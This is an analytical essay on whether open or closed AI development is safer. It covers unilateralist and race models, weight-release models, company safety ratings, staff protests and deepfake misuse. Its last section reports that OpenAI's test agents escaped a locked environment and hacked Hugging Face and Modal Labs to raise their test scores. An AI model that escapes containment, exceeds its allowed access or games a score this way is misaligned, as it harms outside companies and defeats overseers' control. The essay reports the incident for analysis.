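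The evidence that closing drives people out is weaker than the evidence that openness helps recruitment, and it mostly concerns the freedom to publish. Brundage and Cunningham both worked on policy or economics, where results may be unwelcome to the company and a researcher's reputation depends on being seen as independent. An engineer who trains models may care less about publishing, particularly if only a closed laboratory will give her enough computing power. Limits on publishing could therefore push out people who study the effects of AI but few of those who build it. A closed laboratory would then lose some of its internal critics, even if its engineers were just as altruistic as those at an open one.

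## Models of how motive and the number of actors affect risk

Even if openness brought in people with better motives, AI development wouldn't necessarily become safer, because people who mean well can misjudge a danger or skip precautions out of fear of what a rival would do with the same technology. Formal models can help separate the effect of motives from the effect of the number of people able to act.

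### Mistakes by people who mean well

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one person can take a harmful step alone, the chance that someone takes it rises with the size of the group, even if everyone wants what is best for the world.

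In their model, each person's estimate of the step's value is the true value plus a random error. Someone takes a harmful step only if their error is large enough to make it look good. If each of N people has a chance p of making such an error, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the step's true value is −1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of thinking the step is good. In a group of four, the chance that at least one person takes it is about 50%. The most optimistic member determines whether the step is taken, even if the group's average estimate is accurate.

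The same formula shows how much more careful a larger group has to be:

| People who could take the step | Chance for each person | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 4.9% |

The five could be the heads of closed laboratories, and the hundred could be people able to modify a dangerous released model. Even if each of the hundred is five times as careful as each of the five, the hundred are more likely as a group to cause an accident. Each would have to be about 20 times as careful for the two groups to pose the same risk.

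Better motives can't reduce the part of p that comes from honest mistakes. If 0.7 percentage points of each person's 1% risk came from recklessness or malice and 0.3 from honest mistakes, perfect motives would still leave the group of a hundred with a 26% risk.

People can also allow for the curse by demanding stronger evidence before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under their assumptions, each member of a group of four should act only if the step's value looks higher than 1, rather than 0. The chance that somebody takes the harmful step then falls from 50% to about 9%. But the group will also sometimes miss good opportunities. If the step's true value were +1, the chance that somebody takes it would fall from almost 100% to 94%.

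Actors could also agree to follow a vote or an existing rule. In 1974, American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA so they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until a conference agreed on guidelines the following year. A well-meaning person has a reason to defer to the group, but someone who only wants to be first may ignore it. A vote is harder to organise among people who download a model, since they may not know who the others are.

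The curse can also prevent good outcomes. If a pause in AI development works only when every laboratory joins, one laboratory that wrongly thinks the pause is harmful can make it fail. This also becomes more likely as the number of laboratories grows.

One objection is that people who defied their peers have often done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They accept that history doesn't clearly support telling people to conform, but reply that the successes may be more memorable than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, uses their concession about history against them.

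The objection seems weaker for irreversible steps, such as releasing a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that nobody can ensure every downloaded copy gets safety updates.

### When the actors aren't independent

The 63% figure assumes that people make mistakes independently, but AI developers read the same papers and use the same tests. Suppose that nine times out of ten nobody would take the dangerous step, and one time in ten a misleading safety test gives everyone a 10% chance of taking it. Each person's overall chance is still 1%. The chance that at least one person takes the step is now 4.1% for a group of five and 10% for a group of a hundred, which is only about two and a half times as high.

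Another drawback of shared mistakes is that when something goes wrong in the group of a hundred, about ten people take the step at once. The average number who take it is still one, as with independent mistakes. Shared mistakes make the large group safer if a single step is enough to cause a catastrophe, but they leave the expected damage unchanged if each step does separate damage. Bostrom notes that openness could make AI systems more alike, because laboratories would use the same code, and the systems might then all have the same flaw.

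People may also learn from failed attempts. *Safety Cases* (2024), writing about AI systems rather than developers, argues that the simple formula is a poor guide when overseers can see an attempt fail and tighten their controls. Suppose each of the hundred has a 1% chance of trying something dangerous, and nine out of ten attempts fail visibly without doing harm. If nobody reacts, the chance of at least one harmful attempt is 9.5%. If the first failure leads to controls that stop everyone else, the chance is 6.3%. Such controls would be hard to impose on people who already have the weights.

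The number of downloads also overstates N if most of the people who download a model can't take the step in question. If a dangerous use needs a huge data centre, giving the weights to thousands of people with laptops adds little risk of that use.

### How rivalry affects safety

Developers also react to what they expect their rivals to do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If μ is large, which team wins depends more on capability than on how much safety each team gives up.

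A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Here e is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds another team winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and the extra danger in those cases costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

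s = μ / (e × n)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least as large as en. When μ = 1, the chances are:

| Number of teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 50% |

Doubling the number of teams has the same effect on danger as doubling their enmity. So if openness doubled the number of serious competitors, it would also have to halve their enmity to keep the danger the same.

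Enmity is different from selfishness. A team that cares deeply about humanity may have very high enmity if it expects a rival to use AI to set up a dictatorship, while a selfish team may have low enmity if it owns shares in its rivals. So an open project could attract more altruistic people without making the race any safer.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their equations also work when one team differs. Suppose that μ = 1 and there are two teams, one with an enmity of 1 and one that doesn't care who wins and only wants to avoid a disaster. The second team takes every precaution. Compared with a race in which both teams have an enmity of 1, its rival raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%.

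If it has four rivals, the chance falls only from 80% to 76%. The indifferent team sets its safety at 0.40, compared with 0.23 for the others. It cuts corners because if it loses, a more dangerous team will win. One team's good motives can therefore make a large difference in a race between two teams, but in a race with many teams, even one that cares only about safety takes large risks.

### Whether rivals should know each other's capabilities

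In this race, the risk of disaster rises as teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each also knows the other's.

A team that knows it's weak gambles by cutting its precautions. Judging by its title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar effect. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader also cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close behind.

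However, if enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. More teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot (high μ), because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3% when μ = 5, but raises it from 56% to 72% when μ = 1.

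In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) conclude instead that secrecy gives a company more to gain from breaking a mutual slowdown. In their model, two companies continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, they risk a disaster that would end both companies' profits. If a company breaks the slowdown and can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

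The difference arises because the teams in the older model choose their safety level only once, so they can't promise to slow down if others do, or to speed up if someone cheats. If AI companies can watch and respond to each other over several years, Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions seem more realistic, and openness about capabilities could help the companies slow down. Releasing the weights of an old AI system wouldn't be enough, because the companies need to know about each other's unreleased systems.

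### Room to pause and promises to share

Bostrom worries that the leader in a race to develop AI may need time to make its AI safe after the rest of the system is finished. If this takes six months, a developer with a year's lead can do the work and still be first, but one with a three-month lead would be overtaken. The same problem arises if safety measures make the AI slower. Openness shortens the lead, and if enough competitors are close behind, at least one will probably be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

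The best open-weight models are three or four months behind the best closed models on general tests. If the leading closed laboratory paused for six months and open-weight developers kept up their pace, their models would overtake it. Another closed laboratory might overtake it even sooner.

But openness could also reduce the pressure to race. Bostrom argues that developers have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to share fully in the benefits of advanced AI even when somebody else builds it first. In the race model, this would lower enmity. For example, if openness increased the number of teams from five to ten but lowered enmity from 1 to 0.2, the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 50%.

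Competitors have to believe the promise to share, though. Bostrom points out that a laboratory could get the early benefits of openness and avoid the later dangers by closing at the right moment. But if it can close whenever it likes, its openness now doesn't commit it to sharing later. For example, a few weeks after OpenAI launched, its research director already expected it to become less open. Bostrom suggests other ways to give developers a stake in each other's success, such as owning shares in each other or setting up joint research ventures. These wouldn't require developers to release anything, but they might not reassure a team whose main fear is that a rival will use AI to gain political power.

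In Gan's model, laboratories slow down if they all publish each advance immediately, because none can get ahead by hurrying. Each laboratory's research also makes everyone's AI more capable, so the laboratory faces all the danger its research adds. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some work private. Partial openness may therefore narrow the gap between competitors, as Bostrom fears, while still leaving them a reason to race.

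### Models of releasing weights

The race models are about building AI, while *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) is about whether a laboratory should release the weights of a finished model that people could use for both attack and defence. If the laboratory withholds them, skilled attackers and defenders will each eventually find a substitute, for example by stealing the weights or using a competitor's model. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718 and λ is the rate at which the group finds one.

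In Commey's main example, λ, the yearly rate of finding a substitute for the withheld model, is 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, 39% of the skilled attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute, so withholding the weights leaves a larger share of defenders without one. But it also keeps the model from casual attackers, who are unlikely to find a substitute.

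Commey compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Release the weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders early access, then release | 31.3% |
| Keep the weights private | 18.3% |
| Release the weights with few restrictions | 6.8% |

These percentages aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Private weights are best in 7.7% of cases when the range is narrow and in 32.3% when it is wide.

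*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) is more favourable to early access for defenders. Early access beats immediate public release, the only alternative tested, in 80–95% of its simulations, depending on the AI model released. In these simulations, the attacker stays one generation behind during the early period. In Commey's model, attackers may find a substitute before defenders finish setting up their protection, which makes a head start less valuable.

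Commey's model represents motive as the share of the harm that a laboratory counts as its own loss. Suppose releasing an AI model would earn the laboratory $100 million and do $400 million of harm to the public. The laboratory will release it if it counts less than a quarter of the harm, but not if it counts more. More altruism above that threshold does not change the decision, so a laboratory that counts 30% of the harm and one that counts all of it will both withhold the AI model.

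### Whether structure outweighs motive

The argument that structure matters more than motive depends partly on how many people openness adds. Openness could increase the number of people able to take a dangerous step from five to thousands. To cancel this out, each person would have to be hundreds of times less likely to take it. The surveys and experiments described earlier found much smaller differences in motive, or none.

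Competition can also favor reckless developers, regardless of what most developers want. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that those willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. It adds that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival.

Self-interest can also be enough to make developers slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that care only about profit will always race if the danger is low, but won't if it's high enough. Suppose their profits grow by 20% a year if they both race, and by 10% if they both keep pace with safety research. Slowing down together is then more profitable if racing carries a risk of disaster above 10% a year. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly finds that two rival countries may both choose to pause if a catastrophe would harm them enough.

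But a 9% annual risk of disaster would be appalling for everyone else, and these two companies would earn more by racing. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would find it easier to slow down if they also counted the losses to society. So motive matters most when the danger is serious but not quite large enough to deter a company that cares only about profit from racing.

Gan's illustrative figures suggest that motive could matter a lot if every laboratory had better motives. His three laboratories race partly to win a commercial prize and partly because each ignores the danger it creates for the others. His results imply that if they all counted that danger but still wanted the prize, roughly 60% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common speed limit would close, or about 80% in his lower-risk scenario. Removing only the prize would close over 90% of the gap, or 69% in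 the lower-risk scenario.

One careful laboratory achieves much less, because if it alone adopts the speed that would be best for all three, the others only partly slow down. Gan also expects little from the voluntary accord that six leading AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. A binding limit would change the structure of the race, but someone would have to want it enough to propose it and give up a possible lead.

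Motives can also change the danger that everyone else faces. Suppose a few of the hundred people in the earlier example build a safeguard that makes each person 90% less likely to cause an accident. The chance of at least one accident falls from 63% to 9.5%. The simple formula doesn't account for this because it holds each person's p fixed. If openness attracts people who build such safeguards, even a few of them could greatly reduce the risk, provided others can't easily remove the safeguards.

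### Who can be trusted with concentrated power

Keeping the number of actors small gives each of them more power. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk's early argument for OpenAI, that no small group can have an AI superpower "if everyone has AI powers". Krakovna reports that many people fear letting one organisation create advanced AI and determine its values.

Closed development might attract the people we would least want to control advanced AI. Someone who hopes to control it has a reason to join or found a laboratory that keeps it private, because releasing it would give control away. This could matter even if only a few such people reached the top. Musk and Krakovna worry about concentrated power, but neither shows that closed laboratories select for people who want it. People also choose closed laboratories because they think released weights are dangerous. OpenAI's founders were negotiating over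 who would control the company when it was still a small non-profit that encouraged its staff to publish, so openness doesn't necessarily keep ambitious people away.

If there is such a selection effect, it could cancel the advantage of having fewer actors. A hundred people with a 0.2% chance each of doing something catastrophic pose the same total risk as five laboratory heads with a chance of about 4% each. The heads would have to be 20 times as likely to do it. That is a large difference, but it may be plausible because, unlike ordinary developers, they sought and won control of powerful companies.

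Motives also matter more when there are few actors. If a single person controls the most advanced AI, halving the chance that they abuse it halves the risk. If a hundred people each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, halving each person's chance lowers the total risk only from 63% to 39%. The choice of leaders therefore affects risk more in closed development than in open development.

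## Safety work, staff pressure and harmful use in practice

A developer's good intentions reduce risk only if they change what the developer does. Companies' safety practices, protests by their staff, and the harm people do with their models are partly on the public record, which allows a rough comparison of how open and closed developers behave.

### Safety ratings of nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, rates nine companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. The index uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing, and "existential safety", which means preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

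The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The overall score is an average on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

| Company | Country | Weights of its best model | Overall score | Published safety framework | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
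|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Private | 2.66 | Yes | 46 |
| OpenAI | US | Private | 2.28 | Yes | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | Private | 2.01 | Yes | 40 |
| Meta | US | Private | 1.32 | Yes | 9 |
| Z.ai | China | Released | 0.88 | No | 0 |
| Alibaba | China | Private | 0.87 | No | 4 |
| xAI | US | Private | 0.65 | Yes | 0 |
| DeepSeek | China | Released | 0.47 | No | 0 |
| Mistral | France | Released | 0.33 | No | 0 |

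The three companies that release their best models average 0.56, and the other six average 1.63, a gap of about one letter grade. Only three of the 84 possible groups of three companies average 0.56 or less, so the gap would be unusual if openness had nothing to do with the scores.

But three of the closed companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are also at or near the frontier. Without them, the gap between closed and open developers shrinks from 1.07 points to 0.39. That smaller gap could easily be chance, since three of the 20 possible groups of three from the remaining six companies have an average as low as the open developers'. Much of the original gap may reflect how close a company is to the frontier. Size seems to explain less, since Meta and Alibaba are among the world's largest technology companies and still score poorly.

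It's harder to separate openness from country, because the index doesn't include any American company that releases its best model. In China, Alibaba keeps its best model private and scores almost the same as Z.ai, which releases its own.

Whether a company has published a safety framework is more closely linked to its country than to its openness. These frameworks set out how a company will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. All five American-owned companies have published one, and none of the other four, including Alibaba, has done so. The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments because they respond more to government rules and standards. American companies also face new state laws on frontier AI, so their published frameworks partly reflect compliance.

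The institute's definition of safety also affects the gap. One indicator counts against companies that release weights, because others can then remove the safeguards. But the institute also gives credit for letting customers run a model privately and for giving outside researchers deep access, both of which favour open developers. The experts chose their own weightings, so the net effect is unclear.

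The models differ less than the companies do. On AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, Z.ai's open-weight model scored 94%, the highest of the eight models tested. DeepSeek's scored 78%, about the same as the closed models from Google and xAI, while Mistral's scored only 40%. However, these scores are for the models as released, before anyone else had modified them.

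The difference in published safety research is larger. The institute's list covers technical work that could help prevent extreme harm and leaves out research on capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for 114 of the 127 papers, and the three open developers account for none. The institute built on an existing tracker that didn't originally cover the Chinese companies or Mistral, so it may have missed some of their work. Z.ai told the institute that it has a safety team with more than ten technical staff, so a developer with no published papers may still be doing safety work.

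Meta can be compared before and after it launched a closed flagship model. Before the launch, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) placed it among the weaker companies. By the summer of 2026, Meta had launched Muse Spark with private weights, published a fuller safety framework, and risen from sixth place to fourth. But it had also changed its AI leadership, and the experts linked that change to its new attitude to risk. The new leaders could therefore have caused both the closure and the better grade.

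Closed developers have also weakened some of their promises. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models if its safety procedures fell behind. It now commits to delay development only while it believes it has a significant lead. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their pause commitments too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have established a durable alternative.

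Under OpenAI's condition, an open developer's release of a dangerous model could lead OpenAI, a closed developer, to lower its own standards, even if everyone at OpenAI cared about safety as much as before.

The index leaves out some of the most relevant open developers. It doesn't include Moonshot AI, which makes the best open-weight model, or non-profits such as Ai2 and EleutherAI, where one might most expect to find people working for the public benefit. So it is better evidence about three companies than about open development in general.

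### Who does outside safety research, and who pays for it

Bostrom predicted that outsiders would put a larger share of their effort into safety than a developer's own staff would. Outsiders need a model's weights for some safety research. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to work out what the numbers inside a model do, and they can't see those numbers when they can only send questions to a closed service.

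Anthropic and OpenAI give outside safety researchers credit to use their services, typically up to $1,000. They reserve deeper access for a few testing partners. By contrast, anyone can study the internal workings of a model from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. DeepSeek also releases copies of its models saved at different points in training, which the Future of Life Institute considers useful for outside research.

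But the closed laboratories provide more of the money and supervision. A Google DeepMind fund gives $5 million to $15 million a year to outside safety research. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a global fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic pays for four-month research fellowships, and staff from all three companies mentor newcomers through a training programme called MATS. The institute found no grants or mentoring of this kind from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral, nor from Meta or xAI.

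These sums are small for the industry. OpenAI's $7.5 million is less than some of its top researchers can earn in a year. Still, this funding makes it harder to divide safety researchers into altruistic outsiders and self-interested insiders. A student with a Google grant and a supervisor from Anthropic might study a DeepSeek model. The student may care about the public benefit, want a job at Anthropic, or both. The closed companies may also have mixed reasons, since mentoring helps them find people to hire.

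Outside safety work is probably a small share of the projects that use open models, since people on Hugging Face mostly change models to improve performance. However, a count of projects can be misleading because some take much longer than others. Suppose that only 1% of the 113,000 adaptations of Qwen models were about safety, but that each took 500 hours while the others took five:

| Type of project | Projects | Hours each | Total hours |
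|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,130 | 500 | 565,000 |
| Other | 111,870 | 5 | 559,350 |

In this invented example, safety would make up 1% of the projects but half of the work. If each safety project took only ten hours, safety would make up about 2% of the work. A test of Bostrom's prediction would therefore have to estimate the hours people spent on a random sample of projects, not just count projects.

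Some of this safety work might have happened without the weights. One more release adds little if a student would otherwise have studied a smaller open model, but it accounts for all of her safety work if she would otherwise have gone into another field. Either way, her results may not fully apply to the best closed models, whose weights she can't examine.

### Letters and resignations

Some people inside closed laboratories have put pressure on their employers or on governments. "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 request for tools to slow AI development, had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

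OpenAI employees who signed the letter weren't opposing their employer, since OpenAI responded with a statement agreeing that the world might one day need to slow frontier development. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the statement.

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees then signed an open letter urging their companies to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI added limits on domestic surveillance to its Pentagon contract after a public backlash, but in May 2026 it agreed to let the military use its models on classified networks for any "lawful operational use".

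Companies can later reverse what staff have won, as Google did. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and at least a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. In 2024 it fired more than 50 people after protests over a contract with the Israeli government, and in 2025 it removed the passage on weapons from its principles.

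Resigning is usually a bigger personal sacrifice than signing a letter. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned, suggesting that it was hard to ensure the company's values guided its actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same month because she feared advertising in ChatGPT would push the company to make people more dependent on the chatbot. Scripps News reported both departures.

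In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly criticised its safety practices. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. Their support suggests that his worries weren't unusual at Anthropic, but it also shows that people with the same worries can disagree about whether to leave. Someone may stay for the pay, or because they think they can make the company safer from inside.

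### Whether scarce skill gives staff their power

Curi argues that a small group of elite researchers has changed company policy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California that would require independent audits. Employees told Curi they had helped push the company away from resisting regulation.

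An OpenAI spokesperson instead said that the company's policy depends on what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is improving. Executives were also responding to a political backlash and more scrutiny of safety incidents. The employees may have made a difference, but they have reason to exaggerate it, and the company has reason to play it down.

Curi says the researchers have influence largely because they are hard to replace. Pay packages for the most sought-after people have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep these people.

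A simple calculation shows why scarcity matters. Suppose that a policy is worth $25 million to a company, and that each employee who opposes it has a 10% chance of resigning:

| Opponents of the policy | Cost to replace each | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 20 leading researchers | $50 million | $100 million |
| 200 office staff | $100,000 | $2 million |

The company would drop the policy if the researchers opposed it but keep it if the office staff did, even though the office staff feel just as strongly and are ten times as numerous. The researchers' motives still matter, because the company would lose nothing by keeping the policy if none of them minded it. Scarce skills give staff bargaining power, and their motives determine what they use it for. The same researchers could use it to demand more computing resources or higher pay.

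This power has limits. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Curi presents the firings as a sign of how much dissent the company will tolerate, but OpenAI's stated reason concerned information rather than opinions, and Curi doesn't say whether the three had criticised the company. The firings could discourage other critics even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

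There's less sign of similar pressure at the leading open developers. The Future of Life Institute's experts noted that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had no reported cases of whistleblowing or retaliation. Their staff may be content, may raise concerns privately, or may fear the consequences of speaking out. Some signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" work at Google and Meta, which release some models and keep others private, so these signatories can't be clearly classed as staff of open or closed developers.

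Willison notes that shortly before that statement, another open letter had defended open-weight models as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. Anthropic didn't sign it but said it had never called for a ban on such models. Support for the letter shows that people value openness, but it doesn't show what they would do if their employer were about to release a dangerous model.

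Openness could strengthen or weaken staff pressure. Publishing a laboratory's methods makes its researchers easier to replace, but a public record of good work also helps them find other jobs. Staff who object to a model have to persuade an open company before it releases the weights, whereas a closed company can still withdraw a model after launch.

### How people use open models to cause harm

For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed contributors to an open-source tool for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. Most deepfakes online are pornography of women who haven't consented, as Widder points out in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022).

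According to a summary by the technologist Ehmke, the developers gave four main arguments for why they weren't responsible for such uses. They cited "freedom zero", the principle that people may run free software for any purpose, and the openness of the project. They also compared the technology to a hammer, which can be used well or badly, and argued that deepfakes were inevitable.

These arguments don't show that the developers wanted anyone to get hurt. A person can sincerely believe in free software, enjoy the technical work, and still help abusers. Widder also separates harm caused by how software is built from harm caused by how people use it. In the Open Source Initiative's *Building creative restrictions to curb AI abuse*, he discusses how open source brings more scrutiny of how software is built but less accountability for how it is used. Outsiders can inspect the code for flaws,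 but the developers can't control what users do with it.

The interviews also can't show whether openness attracts people who care less about misuse. Anyone who felt responsible for the pornography might have avoided the project or left it, and Widder and colleagues studied an open project without comparing it to a closed one. Some researchers at closed laboratories also see AI development as inevitable.

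Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, measured the problem on a larger scale. They studied adapted versions of image models on Hugging Face and Civitai, another model-sharing site. They collected every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity", which almost always meant that its maker had designed it to produce realistic images of a particular person. They then searched model names, descriptions and tags for signs of sexual use. For ethical reasons, they didn't generate any images.

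Researchers found almost 35,000 models for making deepfakes, most of them on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of the 2,000 models they examined more closely, 96% depicted women, and nothing suggested that the women had consented. Many of the models' descriptions suggested sexual use, although the sites' rules forbade it. People could make such models cheaply on a home computer.

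These numbers don't show how many people were involved. If each maker uploaded 100 models, 350 people would account for all 35,000. The download counts also don't show what people did with the models, and not every deepfake is sexual. But one downloaded model can produce any number of images, and Hawkins and colleagues couldn't count privately shared models.

The study is still strong evidence that openness can bring in people with harmful aims. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs trained the two families of models that Hawkins and colleagues examined most closely, but people outside those companies made the deepfake versions. Good motives among the original engineers would not necessarily have prevented this, and the women depicted are harmed even if most people who adapt models mean well.

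### Harmful use of closed services

Hawkins and colleagues note that closed image services usually have filters that make sexual deepfakes harder to create. But these filters depend on the company choosing to use them well. In early 2026, people used Grok, the closed model from Elon Musk's xAI, to make huge numbers of sexualised images of real people.

The Future of Life Institute cites a Bloomberg report that Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours. Other researchers found that it had made about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, of which around 23,000 depicted children.

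This number of images can't be compared directly with the 15 million downloads of deepfake models, which are copies of tools. But Grok shows that a closed service can do harm faster than a set of downloadable models, because using it takes no technical skill and it may already have millions of users.

xAI's first response, on 4 January, was to warn that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. This put the responsibility on users, much as the open-source developers had with their comparison to a hammer. On 15 January the company announced that it had stopped the Grok account on X, Musk's social network, from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Investigators found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X.

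So xAI had much more control over misuse than the developers of an open model would have had, but it used that control late and incompletely. Other companies could also pressure it. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an NBC News report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store. That threat would have little effect on someone running a downloaded model on their own computer.

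Not all closed companies behave like xAI. OpenAI regularly publishes reports on malicious uses of its systems that it has disrupted. A company that watches for misuse will find more of it, so a long list of incidents may reflect good monitoring as well as a dangerous product. Developers of open models can't see most of what people do with their models, so they have no comparable records.

### The attack on Hugging Face

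In July 2026, a closed laboratory's own AI systems, rather than its users, caused harm. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on the test.

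METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. It said they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring program worked rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI's technical report that month dated the attack to 11–13 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

The attack is poor evidence that people at OpenAI have worse motives than people at open laboratories. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone at the company wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. Testing how well AI can hack is a normal part of safety work, so staff who cared a lot about risk might have been more likely to run the test. The staff who ran it made the mistake of relying on an environment that couldn't contain the agents.

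It does show that a company can keep a model's weights private and still fail to contain the model's effects. OpenAI had the second-highest score in the safety index published that month, so a relatively good rating does not rule out a serious accident.

OpenAI paused some of its model training after the attack, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. An open developer could also pause training, but it couldn't stop others from running agents built on weights it had already released. On the other hand, outsiders might have noticed the problem before the test if they had been able to study OpenAI's agents earlier.

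An open laboratory with equally capable agents might have had the same accident, or a worse one if it had fewer people monitoring its tests. A fair comparison would need the number of accidents at each kind of laboratory and the number of similar tests each kind had run. A laboratory that never tests its agents for hacking would have no accidents in such tests, but its models could still be dangerous when other people use them.
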